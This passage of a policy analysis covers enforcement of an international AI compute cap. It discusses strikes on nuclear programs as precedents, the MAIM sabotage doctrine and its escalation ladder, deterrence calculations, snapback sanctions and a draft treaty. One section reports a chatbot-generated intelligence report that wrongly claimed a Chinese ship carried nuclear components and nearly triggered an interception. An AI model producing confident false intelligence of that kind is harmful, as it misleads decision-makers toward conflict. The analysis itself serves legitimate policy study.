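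An attacker could therefore stop a buried data center without reaching the chips. The delay would be shorter than if the chips were destroyed, because the owner can repair a cooling tower in weeks or months and keep spares in the tunnel. A strike that might have destroyed an above-ground project would only interrupt a buried one, and the attacker would have to strike again.

Burial also slows the violator down. If digging made the slow breakout's construction take three years instead of one, the whole project would take 48 months. A rival that noticed the work in month 8 and completed its response by month 17 would have 31 months to spare instead of seven. Tunneling on that scale also produces a great deal of rock, which satellites can see. A state that dug the tunnel before joining the cap would avoid this delay and could call it a civil defense project.

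A rival may be tempted to attack a hardened data center during construction, while it still can. In 2012 Ehud Barak, then Israel's defense minister, warned that Iran was moving its nuclear program into a "zone of immunity" where Israeli bombs could no longer stop it. He argued that Israel would have to decide whether to attack before Iran reached that zone, rather than wait until Iran started building a weapon. A government that applied this reasoning to AI would bomb an unfinished site because of the computing that might later be done there. A cap could reduce the temptation by banning hardened AI sites, since excavation is easier to verify than anything that happens on a chip.

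### Strikes on nuclear programs

Governments have bombed each other's nuclear facilities several times, so there is some history of how long such attacks delay a determined state.

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started running. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Iraq to start the kind of program it was meant to prevent. On her account, Iraq had been drifting toward the ability to build nuclear weapons but had no organized effort to build one. The reactor was poorly suited to the purpose, and French staff and international inspectors were expected to monitor it. After the attack, Saddam Hussein began a secret program based on enriching uranium. The program was badly run, but ten years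 later Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon.

Braut-Hegghammer's argument is stronger on how Iraq organized its program than on what Iraq intended. Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied captured Iraqi records, found that Saddam had been thinking since the late 1970s about what a bomb would let him do to Israel. Braut-Hegghammer also accepts that the strike forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. The strike may therefore have both delayed an Iraqi bomb and increased Iraq's desire for one. The 1991 Gulf War ended the program, mostly through the inspections that followed, because the air campaign had missed a large part of the work that nobody had known where to target.

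Israel's 2007 strike on Syria is the most favorable precedent for bombing. On September 6, Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria had been building in secret in its eastern desert with North Korean help. The United States had declined to bomb it, partly because the CIA was confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that it was part of a weapons program. Israel didn't publicly acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, which let Bashar al-Assad deny that he had lost anything worth avenging, and he didn't retaliate. As far as outsiders know, Syria never tried to rebuild. It had depended on one site and one foreign supplier, and from 2011 it was in a civil war.

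Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites and scientists on June 13, 2025. On June 22, the United States dropped bunker-busting bombs on the Fordow and Natanz enrichment plants and fired cruise missiles at a third site. An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program by a few months. About a week later, the Pentagon's spokesman put the delay at one to two years. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought that Iran could be enriching again within months. These estimates differ partly because they measure different things, and restarting some centrifuges is much easier than rebuilding everything needed for a weapon.

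Inspectors also lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had already enriched most of the way to weapons grade. The uranium would fit in a few vehicles. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency in July, so outsiders knew less about the program than before the bombing. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again eight months after the first strikes.

| Strike | What the program depended on | What followed |
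|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | One reactor from France | A larger, secret program by another route |
| Syria, 2007 | One reactor built with North Korean help | No known attempt to rebuild |
| Iran, June 2025 | Many sites and its own industry and experts | Disputed delay, fewer inspections, another war |

A country with a leading AI industry is more like Iran than Syria. It has many sites, thousands of skilled people, and AI models that are even easier to move than enriched uranium. If it imports its best chips, though, it shares some of Syria's weakness, because a strike would do more damage if suppliers refused to replace the destroyed hardware. This is a reason to have an export cutoff ready on the day of the strike.

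The most important lesson for a cap may be that a strike can end inspections. A state that has just been bombed will probably expel inspectors, stop declaring its data centers and split its work among smaller sites. In the deterrence model, the strike takes away much of the gain from this breach but lowers the chance of detecting the next one. Iraq did something similar with its nuclear program after Israel's 1981 strike, and outsiders learned how far the program had got only after the 1991 Gulf War.

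### Planning for strikes on China

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, included strikes on Chinese data centers among the measures Washington should study. His *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is close or already exists and examines how it would affect American competition with China.

Stokes considers what the United States could do if China were about to build AGI first or had already done so. It could steal or sabotage the technology. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes his view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The United States could also bomb the data centers with conventional weapons, before or after China had AGI. Stokes calls this the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war,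 in a passage that the French site Developpez.com translated in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires* (2026). Bombing would also cross a line that neither country has crossed with the other.

In the CNAS report, Stokes formally recommends an exercise in which officials would rehearse intervening against a Chinese AGI project to learn when and how they would act, although much of the press coverage gave the impression that he wanted strikes. He also wants a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the abilities of the leading models. At an event the following week, he said that agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence they would need before acting. They would also have to choose which facilities to target and which weapons to use.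 William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, replied that hitting Chinese data centers over their possible future use would be "the height of recklessness".

Some of Stokes's own analysis weakens the case for carrying out such a plan. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because the state that had it would still need to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. If so, a strike would prevent less harm than people who expect instant dominance believe. He also warns that AGI may not arrive at a distinct or observable moment, in which case there would be no obvious time to order a strike.

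In the deterrence model, a strike is worth carrying out only if the risk of war is low. With a harm of 80, a direct cost of 5 and a loss of 1,000 to the punisher if war follows, that risk must be below 6.7 percent for a strike that prevents 90 percent of the harm. If the strike prevents half of the harm, which is closer to what a delay of a year or two might achieve, the risk must be below 3.5 percent. Few officials would put the risk from bombing dozens of sites in China that low.

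They might accept a higher risk if they thought the harm was far greater, as people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone do. If the harm were ten times as great, the half-effective strike would be worth carrying out at any risk of war below 39.5 percent. Two governments that agree about every military fact could therefore reach opposite decisions, and the violator would have to guess how much harm the government it faced expected.

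Planning could still help leaders decide sooner, because officials would already have chosen targets and debated the evidence. Decision time makes up much of the rival's delay in the two breakout examples, at three months in the slow case and one month in the fast case. China would probably learn of serious preparations and might become more cautious, or it might spread its chips among more sites and start building underground. China has not agreed to a cap, so an American strike today would punish it for exceeding a limit it never accepted.

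## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the risk of war

Whether a government would attack a rival's data centers depends heavily on how much harm it expects from the rival's AI. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the scheme by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in which rivals threaten to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance, assumes that governments will expect the worst. Such fear would make the threat easier to believe, but it could also lead a government to start a war over a project that was never dangerous.

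### The argument for MAIM

The argument has four steps:

1. A state with the only superintelligence could dominate or destroy its rivals, so an attempt to build one threatens their survival.
2. Advanced AI projects are easy to sabotage.
3. States that feel threatened will therefore sabotage such a project before it succeeds.
4. Every state can foresee this, so none will try.

Hendrycks and Khoja attribute the threat to survival mostly to speed. A state whose AI did the work of superhuman scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might eventually find a way to neutralize its rivals' nuclear weapons. Promises to use this power peacefully would not reassure anyone. If the state lost control of its AI, that would also endanger its allies, so even they would have a reason to interfere.

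Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one state would get so far ahead. From 2022 to 2025 China stayed only about six months behind the United States, and it could probably steal a better American model. A defender of MAIM, replying under their article, accepts that a small gap gives states less reason to attack. But if research speeds up, a gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. If research ran ten times faster, six months of it would equal five years at the earlier pace.

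The same reply counts stealing a model's weights as a kind of attack under MAIM, because it narrows the gap. Theft is much less likely than bombing to start a war. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer China's AGI if China builds it first. But theft doesn't help a government that fears losing control of the AI, because it leaves two states with the dangerous model.

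"Easy to sabotage" also needs qualifying, since sabotage and air strikes usually delay a project without ending it. The last step doesn't follow automatically from the others, because a state might expect sabotage and still go ahead if it thought the damage tolerable. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote only that the threat "may" deter states from seeking AI supremacy, although they expected MAIM to become the default.

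Wildeford and Delaney complain that it is unclear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. According to the reply, it is both. The forecast is that states can cripple each other's largest AI projects and will have a motive to do so. The recommendation is that they keep those projects vulnerable as the technology changes, which they might not otherwise do.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible attacks from mild to severe. The last column is a rough guess.

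| Rung | What the attacker does | What the target would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learns how the project works and where it is weak | Often nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to spoil the data, the weights or the training | Faults and disappointing results |
| Open cyberattack | Disables cooling systems or nearby power plants | An attack, but perhaps not who did it |
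| Physical strike | Bombs data centers | An attack and, usually, the attacker |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI | A crisis or a war |

Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary because lesser measures, such as covert sabotage and cyberattacks, would be enough. Evidence from Stuxnet and tabletop exercises makes this doubtful against a determined state.

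*Superintelligence Strategy* makes several proposals to keep states from escalating by mistake. Governments would explain the steps of escalation to each other in advance, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a general war. They would also discuss which AI projects they considered intolerable and tie their threats to specific national security interests, though whether such red lines can work is disputed. Inspections would help them distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI. Controls on chip smuggling would keep reckless governments and extremists, who might ignore the threats, from running large AI projects.

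Under MAIM, data centers would be built far from cities so that an attack would kill as few people as possible. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes the opposite tactic, in which a state protects a likely target by putting it near civilians to make an attack look more likely to escalate. A remote site is safer for the public, but a rival can also threaten it more credibly. This is an advantage for MAIM, but a government that cares about its AI project may consider it a drawback.

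The most demanding proposal is for states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Mueller notes that a state can't maximize both protection, which makes attacks look futile, and vulnerability, which reassures its rivals. Making American AI vulnerable enough to reassure China would be physically hard because there is so much of it and many parts have backups. It would also be politically hard because private companies own most of it, and they would have to accept that their most expensive buildings served partly as targets for China.

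### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But the two threats work differently.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | An AI project that looks like a bid for dominance |
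| Who strikes first | The state that ignores the threat | The state that made the threat |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Stops or delays the project |
| What happens if a state waits | It can still respond, because enough of its weapons survive | It may lose its chance to respond |

MAIM requires leaders to order an attack in peacetime, on a country that may have done nothing except train an AI model, whereas MAD requires them to carry out their threat only after their country has been attacked. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues that MAIM therefore reverses what kept the Cold War peaceful. In his view, peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, while MAIM makes striking first official policy.

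Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is about preemption, and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Their aim is more modest than permanent peace. In their view, MAIM only has to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects MAIM just because it isn't MAD. But the comparison with Iran isn't very reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with after the American strikes, and the campaign led to a second war.

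Perhaps the most important difference is whether a president can safely wait. A president who sees a suspicious blip on radar can wait for confirmation because the country's submarines will still be there tomorrow, but one who suspects that a rival is about to finish a superintelligence might not be able to respond later. Mazarr adds that a state that builds superintelligence before anyone attacks might then be able to block the attack. The threat of attack would therefore encourage a state that is building superintelligence to hurry.

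### Objections on cost, will and legitimacy

Mazarr made several of these criticisms earlier with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller in a March 2025 RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. They also objected there that a state has little reason to stop, since a successful attack would leave it no worse off than stopping would.

The objection is correct if the violator loses only the project when sabotage succeeds. Suppose the project is worth 100 and sabotage has an 80 percent chance of ending it. Trying is then worth 20 on average, while stopping is worth nothing. The violator would prefer to stop only if it expected to lose more than an additional 25 whenever sabotage succeeded. That loss might come partly from wasted money and partly from the danger of further escalation.

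In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja point to the burden of protection and the pressure toward safer methods. They add that rivals also learn from the early rungs. If a state continues after several acts of sabotage, hardens its data centers and refuses to negotiate, its rivals can be sure of its hostile intentions and consider what they call "sober next steps".

That last inference is weaker than it looks, because a state that wanted only to protect an ordinary AI industry would probably also respond to sabotage by improving its defenses and keeping foreigners out. Iran restricted inspectors after the 2025 bombing, but outsiders could infer little from this about whether it had decided to build a weapon.

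Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states would act at all. A government would have to recognize that a rival was about to dominate it, with enough confidence to risk a war. Its officials would also have to overcome a strong bias toward the status quo, in which training AI is a normal business activity and firing missiles at data centers is outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states routinely spy on rival technology and prepare attacks on it, even when the stakes are low. They expect Chinese analysts to understand the importance of AI as well as American ones do.

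This reply is convincing for the lowest steps of the escalation ladder but much less so for the highest, because an agency can copy a rival's files on its own authority, but only a head of government can order a missile strike on another great power.

The evidence about what Chinese leaders believe also conflicts. According to Mazarr, most reports show that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mueller suggests that China might even be content to follow closely behind the United States, let American companies do the expensive pioneering, and then make better use of the results. However, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that American progress had unnerved some Chinese officials and that they were privately discussing arms control. Evan Medeiros, a former US National Security Council official, told the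 paper that China seemed more interested in talks about AI than in talks about nuclear weapons or missile defense. So far, this concern has led Chinese officials toward negotiation.

Rehman and colleagues question the legitimacy of threatening to sabotage another country's AI, calling it "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the state pursuing total dominance is the coercive one, and that its rivals are acting in self-defense. They expect norms to change as governments recognize the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930.

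Mueller's distinction between preemptive and preventive attacks makes this harder to accept. A preemptive attack comes just before an expected enemy attack and may be legal, while a preventive attack is meant to stop a threat from developing later and is usually illegal. Attacking an AI project because it might produce decisive weapons in a year or two looks much more preventive than preemptive.

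A formal cap would somewhat strengthen the legal and political case for retaliation, because the attacker could point to a limit that the rival had accepted and then broken, rather than only to its own opinion that the rival had gone too far. The breach would not make bombing lawful, but other countries might find it easier to support sanctions or overlook covert sabotage.

### Self-deterrence

Fear of nuclear war is the main source of self-deterrence for a state that threatens a nuclear power's AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney think this fear might lead China to leave an American project alone.

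Mueller is certain that some attacks would be too small or ambiguous to bring much risk of a nuclear response, but nobody, perhaps not even the victim, can be sure in advance where the limit lies. An attempt to cripple American AI would clearly exceed it, because that would take far more than a few attacks with low casualties. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A smaller campaign against a few dozen sites might be possible, but it would cause a shorter delay and still be an act of war.

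States may also doubt whether a complex attack would work. James Fearon, in the same collection as Mueller, points out that each side may worry that hackers have secretly penetrated its military systems. A general who isn't sure the missiles will reach their targets has another reason to advise against launching them. Fearon calls this uncertainty a possible "mild force for peace".

The direct cost of an attack is tiny in comparison with a nuclear war, so the punisher's condition in the deterrence model reduces to a limit on the risk of war, x:

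x < e × H/W

Here H/W is how bad the government thinks the breach would be compared with a war. If it thinks the breach would be a tenth as bad and an attack would prevent half of the harm, it should attack only if the risk of war is below 5 percent. If it thinks domination by a rival would be half as bad as a nuclear war, and an attack would still prevent half of the harm, the threshold rises to 25 percent. If it believes superintelligence would kill everyone, it would consider the breach worse than the war and might accept almost any risk.

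The credibility of MAIM therefore depends less on missiles and bombs than on how leaders compare nuclear war with domination by superintelligence, neither of which has happened. Leaders have thought about nuclear war for 80 years and have a fairly clear picture of it. Their picture of domination by superintelligence is much hazier, so most of them would probably hesitate to risk nuclear war to prevent it.

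### The theory of preventive war

History offers some reason to think that frightened states take such risks. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided peacefully. One of his answers was that a state growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep offering generous terms. Robert Powell developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) and showed that large, rapid shifts in power are especially dangerous.

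Suppose States A and B are dividing benefits worth 100, of which 10 arrive this year and 90 later. If they fight now, each has an even chance of taking everything, and each loses 20 from the war. Fighting is therefore worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each. An even split would be worth 50 to each, so they should be able to make a deal.

Now suppose that B will be overwhelmingly stronger next year. It can offer A all 10 of this year's benefits and promise to share the other 90. But even if B is sincere now, nothing will stop it from taking all 90 next year, so A can count on only 10. A attacks now because 30 is better than 10, even though both states would have preferred the even split.

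If B's power grew slowly instead, B could keep A satisfied with a series of small concessions. The argument therefore depends heavily on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and take years to turn into weapons and goods. A rival would then have no good reason to go to war in any particular month. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic in 2026 is some evidence against a slow transition, although it falls well short of a sudden leap.

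The example also shows how A can be self-deterred from all-out nuclear war and still launch a limited preventive attack that might lead to one. If the war cost A 45 instead of 20, fighting would be worth only 5 and A would wait. A nuclear war would cost far more than that, so starting one deliberately would be irrational. But an attack that brings only a 2 percent risk of a war costing 1,000 has an expected cost of 20, the same as in the original example, so A could still prefer to attack.

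Mueller's example of strategic desperation is Japan in 1941. The United States had cut off Japan's oil that summer, and Japanese leaders expected their reserves to run out within a couple of years. Several doubted that Japan could win a long war, but Japan attacked in December because its leaders thought their position would only get worse. Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI would feel similarly. If so, cutting off chip exports to a state might persuade it that it will fall permanently behind, and give it a reason to attack while it still can.

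The Soviet Union, by contrast, lived under an American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 without attacking. Instead, it stole American designs and built its own bomb. The comparison is imperfect, because the American arsenal was small at first and could not have given the United States control of the Soviet Union, but the case still shows that a state can respond to a frightening monopoly by catching up.

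Fearon, whose theory underlies much of the case for expecting preventive war, doubts that AGI would create the conditions for one. To overturn nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to let a state destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Such an attack would depend on thousands of steps going right, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. A rival worried about perfect missile defenses could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country. North Korea's nuclear weapons protect it from invasion even though its economy is tiny compared with America's.

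Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict since then to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may win the auction even if it is weaker. A state that is behind in AI and fears for its survival could therefore outbid a leader that merely wants to stay ahead. This makes its threats of sabotage more believable, but it also means that superintelligence would not give the leader the total dominance that justified the threats.

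A trailing state also has less to lose than the leader if both sides sabotage each other's AI. Mueller compares this to a chess player giving up a rook for the opponent's queen. Threatening to respond in kind would therefore do little to deter the state most tempted to attack. The leader might also be tempted to attack its rivals to preserve its advantage.

Fearon also warns against assuming that AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow. He writes that under this assumption, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI work everywhere, by force if necessary. No government acts as if it believes this, but a few frightened officials in the right positions might.

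### How the same belief makes mistakes likelier

A government never knows for certain that a rival is attempting a breakout. Let b be its estimate of the chance. An attack prevents harm only if the suspicion is correct, so the government should attack when:

b × e × H > C + xW

The table uses the strong response from the deterrence model, which prevents 90 percent of the harm, has a direct cost of 5 and carries a 5 percent risk of a war costing 1,000. It compares a government that expects a harm of 100 from a breakout with one that expects 1,000. It also uses the two monitoring systems from the earlier example, in which a rival has a 5 percent chance of attempting a breakout each year. Alarms are correct about 76 percent of the time with the strict system and about 32 percent with the sensitive one.

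| | Expects a harm of 100 | Expects a harm of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks if the chance of a breakout is above | 61% | 6% |
| Alarm it is willing to act on | Strict only | Sensitive |
| Share of real breakouts it attacks | 60% | 90% |
| Violator's expected loss, against a gain of 100 | 78 | 117 |
| Yearly chance of attacking an innocent rival | about 1% | 9.5% |

The calmer government attacks too rarely to deter the violator. The frightened government attacks often enough to deter it, but is also ten times as likely to attack a rival that has done nothing wrong. If it expected slightly more harm, above about 1,220, it would attack without waiting for an alarm, because the ordinary 5 percent chance of a breakout would be reason enough.

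Successful deterrence makes this worse in one respect. Suppose the threat cuts the yearly chance of a breakout from 5 percent to 1 percent. Eleven out of twelve alarms from the sensitive system would then be false, leaving about an 8 percent chance that any given alarm is real. That is still above the frightened government's 6 percent threshold, so it would attack anyway, and nearly all of its attacks would be mistakes.

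Mueller believes that leaders don't start wars by accident, and he finds the historical evidence for this strong. The danger here is that mistaken intelligence could give a leader what seem like sensible reasons to attack deliberately. Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studied the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity.

Some evidence from exercises supports this. In the Two Moonshots scenario, part of the *Infinite Potential* series, RAND asked participants how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who expected the first holder of AGI to gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action. They wanted it so quickly that the government would have had to bypass its usual procedures, which are slow partly because they give people a chance to find mistakes.

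*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash at RAND, sets out the conditions that make such attacks more or less likely. Their work prompted a question in the newsletter Import AI: if the risk of an attack depends on how powerful leaders believe AI will be, might experts who warn them about superintelligence be increasing that risk? Leaders still need those warnings, because without them they would also ignore the dangers that make a cap worthwhile. But people who want governments to take MAIM seriously should probably emphasize how uncertain the evidence would be at least as much as how high the stakes are.

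### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report written with AI caused a close call between the United States and China. According to the report, which circulated across the US military during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

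An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyze a ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The military then prepared to intercept the ship by force, as Biddle recounts in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026). CNN's sources called the report "entirely false", and officials warned of "catastrophic miscalculations" as the military expands its use of AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

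The operation didn't go ahead, so the military avoided the worst outcome, and stopping one ship would not necessarily have started a war. The story also depends on unnamed sources. But it is a worrying precedent for MAIM because the question of what a ship is carrying is much simpler than those AI monitoring would raise. Somebody can inspect a ship's cargo, but an analyst who concludes from intercepted messages and power consumption that a rival has automated its AI research may have no comparable way to check.

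The mistake also required no deception by an enemy. An analyst used a convenient tool, got an alarming answer and passed it on while the country was at war and officers had reason to expect hostile shipments. In a race for superintelligence, officials would have similar expectations about their rival's data centers. They would probably also depend more on AI to analyze the evidence, because they would have a lot of it and little time.

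Deliberate deception would add to the problem. In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned that hostile groups with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). Leaders who can't tell real evidence from fake may believe a false alarm. They may also dismiss a true one, which would give the violator less to fear from being caught.

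### If only missile strikes still work

The lower rungs of the escalation ladder, such as cyberattacks and sabotage, give a worried government alternatives to bombing, but they may not remain available. AI that finds and repairs software flaws could make data centers very hard to hack, and better vetting could keep out saboteurs. Each improvement would make sense for the developer, but together they could leave its rivals to choose between accepting the project and attacking it with missiles.

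The model can show how this changes a government's decision. Suppose the government can choose only one response. Covert sabotage prevents 30 percent of the harm at an expected cost of 10, as in the earlier example, while a missile strike prevents 90 percent at an expected cost of 55. The percentages in the table are estimates of the chance that the rival is attempting a breakout.

| Harm the government expects | Sabotages above | Prefers a missile strike above | If sabotage no longer works, strikes above |
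|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 75% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 3.3% | 7.5% | 6.1% |

When sabotage and missiles both work, a government that expects a breakout to cause a harm of 100 and puts the chance of one at 70 percent chooses sabotage. If sabotage stops working, it chooses missiles on the same evidence. Defenses against hackers therefore lower the amount of evidence needed for a missile strike. But a government that puts the chance at 40 percent would have used sabotage before and now does nothing, so there would be fewer attacks but more violent ones.

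The second row is more troubling for MAIM. A government that expects extreme harm prefers missiles once the chance of a breakout exceeds 7.5 percent, even though sabotage still works. It would hardly use the lower rungs of the escalation ladder unless it had time to try sabotage first and see the result, and in the fast breakout it would not. The ladder is therefore most likely to restrain governments that are only moderately worried, which are also the least likely to start a war.

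Hendrycks and Khoja oppose drastic hardening largely because they recognize the danger of removing the lower rungs. They warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads and could never win a race for superintelligence by building its own data centers. A cap between the United States and China would not remove that motive if it left Russia unable to see or disrupt either country's projects.

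## Arrangements that make retaliation more credible or less necessary

A government that has to choose between bombing a rival and doing nothing will often do nothing, and the rival will expect that. A treaty can give it better options by arranging responses in advance. Sanctions could begin automatically unless somebody stops them, or inspectors could switch off a data center so that no one has to attack it. States could also protect themselves against each other's AI, so that a breach would frighten them less.

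### How snapback works

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from United Nations sanctions. If Iran cheated, Russia or China could veto new sanctions in the UN Security Council. To avoid this, the negotiators included a snapback mechanism, under which sanctions return automatically unless there is agreement to stop them.

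Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), a briefing from an independent group that follows the council, sets out the steps:

1. A party that thinks Iran has seriously broken the deal complains to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to settle the matter.
2. If that fails, the party notifies the Security Council, and a 30-day clock starts.
3. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the council's president has to propose one and hold a vote.
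4. Unless the resolution passes before the 30 days are up, the old sanctions return.

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of the council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members. Normally, the states that want sanctions have to meet that standard, but under snapback the states that wanted to keep sanctions relief had to meet it, so a veto could only help bring the sanctions back. Just Security, a law and policy site, calls this a "veto-proof path".

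Any party to the 2015 Iran nuclear deal could start the process of restoring UN sanctions on its own. The United States tried in August 2020, but it had left the deal two years earlier, and most of the Security Council ignored the attempt.

Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran on August 28, 2025. By then Iran had more than 40 times as much enriched uranium as the nuclear deal allowed, and it had suspended cooperation with inspectors after the June bombing. The three governments had offered to wait if Iran let the inspectors back, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On September 19, a Security Council resolution to continue sanctions relief got only four votes, too few to pass even without a veto. A week later, a six-month extension that China and Russia had proposed in August also got four votes, according to Global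 Issues' *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned on September 28. They ban uranium enrichment and restrict Iran's arms trade, finance and shipping.

### Who refused to comply

Iran, China and Russia don't accept that the sanctions are back. They argue that the three European governments had no right to trigger snapback, and that all the UN measures ended for good on October 18, 2025, when the deal was due to expire.

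Snapback removed the veto from one decision, but China and Russia could still block the decisions needed to enforce it. The committee that oversees the sanctions works by consensus, with help from a panel of experts who investigate violations. In April 2026 China and Russia rejected the candidates for the panel and opposed an American request to update the sanctions list, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that the committee still had no chair in September. By August the dispute had also kept the council from agreeing on leaders for its other committees, the longest such delay in its history, according to Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

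The mandate of the UN Security Council's Iran sanctions panel was due to expire on September 26, 2026. Eleven members voted to extend it, but Russia and China vetoed the extension (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). The council had by then gone a year without any experts (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The United States accuses Russia of breaking the restored arms embargo by sending Iran attack helicopters in January, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster.

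Snapback therefore restored the sanctions on paper without bringing Iran back into compliance, and five months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. The threat of snapback may have done more good than its use. According to Security Council Report, Iran began to exceed the deal's limits only after the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Until then, Iran had reason to fear snapback and some sanctions relief to protect, but afterwards it had much less to lose.

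### What an AI version would need

An AI snapback would first require a concession that could be withdrawn. For example, the United States could lift its chip controls when China joined a cap, on the condition that the controls would return after a breach. China's rare-earth truce with the United States already has a similar feature. China's suspended controls will return on January 10, 2027, unless it extends the pause.

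The sanctions would also have to work without the violator's help. China and Russia could obstruct the Iran sanctions because they were enforced through the UN. Sanctions on chips would work better through the export laws of the few countries that supply them. Export licenses in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could lapse together after a breach without the violator having a vote. The participants should appoint the sanctions monitors when the cap begins, because they may never agree on anyone after a breach.

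The Iranian procedure would be too slow for AI. In the fast breakout, the rival decides to respond two weeks before the violator finishes, so the sanctions would return two weeks late even if the 30-day clock were the only delay. The dispute stage would add more than another month. The slow breakout leaves enough time for both stages, but most of the chips would probably have arrived already.

Somebody also has to trigger snapback. Britain, France and Germany first made a formal complaint in January 2020, suspended it, and then waited until 2025. They finally acted because their right to use snapback would expire in October, the same month Russia would take over the council's presidency. The deadline made their threat believable, but it also left little time for diplomacy. On September 10, the UN's nuclear agency announced an agreement with Iran on resuming inspections, and the Europeans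 had no time to see whether Iran would keep it.

Under an AI cap, a country's trade privileges could lapse each year unless inspectors certified that it was complying. Nobody would then have to make the first accusation. But a government could abuse this by pressing inspectors to withhold a certificate during an unrelated trade dispute.

### Enforcement in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a more complete set of responses, ranging from a written question to an air strike. The United States and China must both agree to the Executive Council's decisions, and the last column follows from that rule.

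| Step | What happens | Time limit | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A country asks another to explain something suspicious | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain | Nobody, though the answer may be false |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors visit the suspected site | Access within 24 hours of the council's decision | The United States or China |
| Finding of a violation | The council can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, or call for sanctions | None | The United States or China |
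| Protective Action | A country sabotages, seizes or destroys the hardware | None | Nobody in advance |

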